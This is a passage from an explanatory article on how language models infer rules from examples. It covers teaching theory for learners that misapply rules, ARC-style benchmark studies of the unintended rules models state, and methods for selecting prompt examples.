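The examples were sufficient for a consistent learner with the right class to find every rule. When Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes mattered and which values were allowed, the models stated 81% to 100% of the "all" and "any" rules correctly. Training helped even more. After they trained a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters, on rules of the "at least a certain number" kind, it stated 97% of new rules of that kind correctly and labelled 98% of new instances correctly. It did about as well on "all" and "any" rules, which its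 training had not included. Much like the transformers trained on conjunctions, this model had learned from training what sort of rule to look for.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives models examples of the results. It reports a different kind of failure, in which models stated rules that usually reproduced the examples but seldom matched the true rule. Most models did better when given the rule alone than when given 512 examples without it.

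Stating a rule and predicting labels are still related. In tests with images, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that models that stated more accurate rules also gave more correct answers. This comparison between models doesn't guarantee that a model has the right rule whenever its answer is right.

### Learners that misapply rules

A model may consider the right rules and still go wrong when it checks them against the examples. Telle and colleagues call this a *deductive error*, and their theory of teaching allows for it. For a learner L, a rule c and an instance x, they write

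γ(c, x) = probability that L gets the label of x under c wrong

Every label in the lesson is correct, but the learner can be wrong about what a rule implies, and it may make that mistake on one occasion and not on the next.

Such errors can make a learner lose the target rule if it rejects any rule after a single failed check. If each check goes wrong 5% of the time, the learner has a 77% chance of keeping the target after five examples and a 60% chance after ten. Telle and colleagues therefore consider a "prudent" learner, which counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and picks a rule with the highest count.

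Even this learner can never be certain, so the standard for a teaching set has to be weaker. Let L(S) be the rule that the learner picks after seeing the examples S, and let sim(c, c\*) be the probability that c and the target c\* give a random instance the same label. S is good enough if

P[ sim(L(S), c\*) ≥ q ] ≥ p

For example, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of picking a rule that agrees with the target on at least 90% of instances. This resembles a PAC guarantee, except that the uncertainty comes from the learner's mistakes rather than from a random choice of examples.

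The definition assumes that someone other than the learner will apply the rule without errors. If the learner has to apply it, Telle and colleagues replace sim with the probability that the learner's own reading of the rule gives the correct label. A learner that misapplies every rule 10% of the time scores 0.9 even if it has picked the target rule.

Teachers should therefore prefer examples that are easy to check. Suppose the target is "ends in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "is a prime number". The number 27, labelled positive, rules that out only if the learner notices that 27 is not prime. The number 13, labelled negative, is safer, because hardly anyone doubts that 13 is prime.

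#### When another example does harm

Telle and colleagues give a numerical example with two rules and two instances. Each rule labels one of the instances positive and the other negative. The learner's checks are wrong 10% of the time on the first instance and 20% on the second. With only the first instance, the prudent learner is sure to pick the target if it checks both rules correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With only the second, the probability is 64%. With both, it is 89%, if ties count as failures.

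They are wrong to conclude that more examples can never hurt the prudent learner as long as errors are equally likely for all rules and occur less than half the time. If we change one number in their case, so that checks on the second instance go wrong 40% of the time, using both instances gives a success rate of 75%, compared with 81% for the first instance alone. The prudent learner gives every check the same weight, so an unreliable check can cancel out a reliable one. A learner that knew how reliable its checks were could avoid this by giving the unreliable ones less weight.

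Finding the best set of examples is hard here too. Telle and colleagues try every set of at most k examples, and they show that the running time probably has to grow with the number of instances raised to a power that depends on k. They also give a lower bound, conditional on the exponential time hypothesis, on the time needed to find the smallest adequate set.

#### A test with multiples of five numbers

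Telle and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set as low as possible. The instances were the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the five rules were "multiple of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. To measure the deductive errors, they asked the model 20 times for each number and each k whether the number is divisible by k.

They then taught each rule with a single positive example, a number divisible by only one of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The prompt asked which of the five divides it. They repeated each question 100 times and called the share of wrong answers the *teaching error*. For examples with few deductive errors, the teaching error was often zero and always below 10%. For other examples, it was often above 50% and sometimes 100%. A learner that makes no mistakes would learn the rule equally well from any of these examples.

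Some numbers still worked well as teaching examples even though the model made many deductive errors on them. Telle and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized the right divisor without checking the others, since the question implied that there was only one. This would explain why the pattern was most common for multiples of 5.

They also tried lessons with two examples, a positive one that fits several rules and a negative one that eliminates all of these except the target. The link between deductive errors and teaching errors was weaker, and the lessons went badly. One of their methods for choosing easy examples gave a teaching error of at most 2% with single examples. With pairs, it gave these results:

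| Target | Positive example | Negative example | Teaching error |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiple of 5 | 35 | 119 | 77% |
| multiple of 7 | 35 | 660 | 64% |
| multiple of 11 | 55 | 190 | 39% |
| multiple of 13 | 429 | 374 | 78% |
| multiple of 17 | 357 | 672 | 100% |

Only two of the five rules fit each positive example, so a learner that ignored the negative example and guessed between those two would have been wrong half the time. GPT-5-nano was wrong more often than that for four of the five targets. Easy checks are evidently not enough when the learner also has to combine two pieces of information.

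The prompt listed all five rules, so the model didn't have to come up with one, and the task was closer to a division exercise than to learning from examples. Telle and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model because, they write, stronger models check these rules almost perfectly and would have made too few errors to study. The theory is still relevant to stronger models when the rules are harder to apply.

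### Right answers from unintended rules

ARC puzzles are a harder test because the solver has to come up with the rule. They also come with no stated hypothesis class. The examples in a puzzle fit many rules, and the designers rely on solvers to prefer the simple one they had in mind.

To find out which rules models prefer, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged each rule by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number and output the second, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the examples and produced the correct answer.

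When the models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison with people is rough, because they saw pictures instead of digits and nearly a fifth of their rules were too unclear to classify. Excluding the unclear rules, the human figure is 9%.

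Many of these rules fit every example, so they are in the version space along with the intended rule. A teacher who wanted to exclude them should have given another example. They cause errors when they disagree with the intended rule on a new grid. In another puzzle, the solver was supposed to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. It fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

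A model can also state the correct rule and still give a wrong answer. Given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

#### More test grids for the same rule

One test grid is a weak check, since an unintended rule may happen to give the right answer on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each, and checked by hand that the examples made the rule clear. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

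If the model's failures had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles, while for many others it found something that works only on some grids. The scores alone don't show whether in those cases it used a different rule or applied a correct one carelessly.

Mondorf and colleagues tested the effect of more examples on a small network that they trained from scratch on these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the language models. This fits the idea that three examples left too many rules possible, although the network learned by changing its parameters rather than from a prompt.

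#### Using the same rule in other ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested some more capable models on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving the usual test grid, each model had to do five other things with the same rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- find an input that leads to a given output

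On the usual test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles, Kimi K2.5 solved 63% and MiniMax M2.5 solved 73%. Gemini passed all five other tests on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47%, Kimi on 39%, Claude on 38% and MiniMax on 21%. On 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training, the share with all five passed was between 1% and 8%. Most of the models ran with little reasoning effort, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the two kinds of test than of what current models can do.

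Part of the gap is unavoidable, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. But we can use the program a model wrote to tell whether it found a different rule or failed to apply the right one. If it found a different rule, its other answers should follow that rule. Beger and colleagues looked at the cases in which the program was correct but another answer was wrong. On the public puzzles, only 21% of these wrong answers agreed with the model's program. So in most of these cases, the model had written down the right rule but failed to apply it, the kind of error that Telle and colleagues describe.

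These tests still depend on what the puzzle's designers count as the rule. In one puzzle, every row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One set of programs for generating more examples extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The original examples fit this broader rule but give no reason to expect it. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on broader versions of the puzzles, only about 3% passed. They see this as a sign that the original examples don't determine the broader rule, and it would be unfair to count the low pass rate against the models.

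### Choosing the examples for a prompt

A prompt writer usually has more examples than they want to include. They could choose the ones that exclude the most rival rules, as a teacher would, or the ones most similar to the instance the model has to label.

The two methods have different aims, which the running conjunction makes visible. Suppose the model has to label 11111, which is negative. The five most similar instances are those that differ from it in one feature: 01111, which is positive, and 10111, 11011, 11101 and 11110, which are negative. Here is how two kinds of learner do with these examples and with the teaching set:

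| Learner | Five most similar instances | Goldman and Kearns's five examples |
|---|---|---|
| consistent learner of conjunctions | 17 rules left, 16 of which label 11111 correctly | only the target left |
| learner that copies the nearest examples | correct by four votes to one | wrong, because 01111 is nearest |

Choosing examples by their similarity to an instance assumes little about the learner, but each new instance needs new examples. A single set of examples chosen to exclude the wrong rules can determine the label of every instance, but only if the learner considers the class of rules the teacher expects and eliminates rules correctly. A language model may resemble either kind of learner, or neither.

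*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* comes close to choosing examples by exclusion. Its method uses a language model to suggest programs and give each one a prior probability. It then chooses the input whose output should be most informative about which program is right, asks for the correct output, and updates the probabilities. An input for which every candidate gives the same output would be useless. On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden programs from their inputs and outputs, the method improved accuracy for most of the language models tested, by up to 22 percentage points and with up to 10.5 fewer examples than the language model needed alone.

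The paper compares the method with a model that chooses its own questions, not with selection by similarity. The method asks for labels without knowing the target, so it is closer to a learner's binary search than to a teacher's choice of 59 and 60. It also depends on the probabilities the language model assigns to programs. The paper identifies errors in these probabilities as a limit on the method's accuracy, so a substitute for the missing hypothesis class helps only as far as it matches the rules that actually occur.

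A third method makes no assumptions about rules. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, try different sets of examples and keep those with which the model scores best. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the method estimates each set's score from the examples in it and tests only the sets that currently look best and their closest competitors. It needed up to 87% fewer calls to the language model than earlier methods, with no loss in performance. Like a teacher who tests a black-box learner between lessons, the method uses measurements in place of knowledge about the learner. These measurements show which examples work for that model on that task, but not which rule the model has learned from them.
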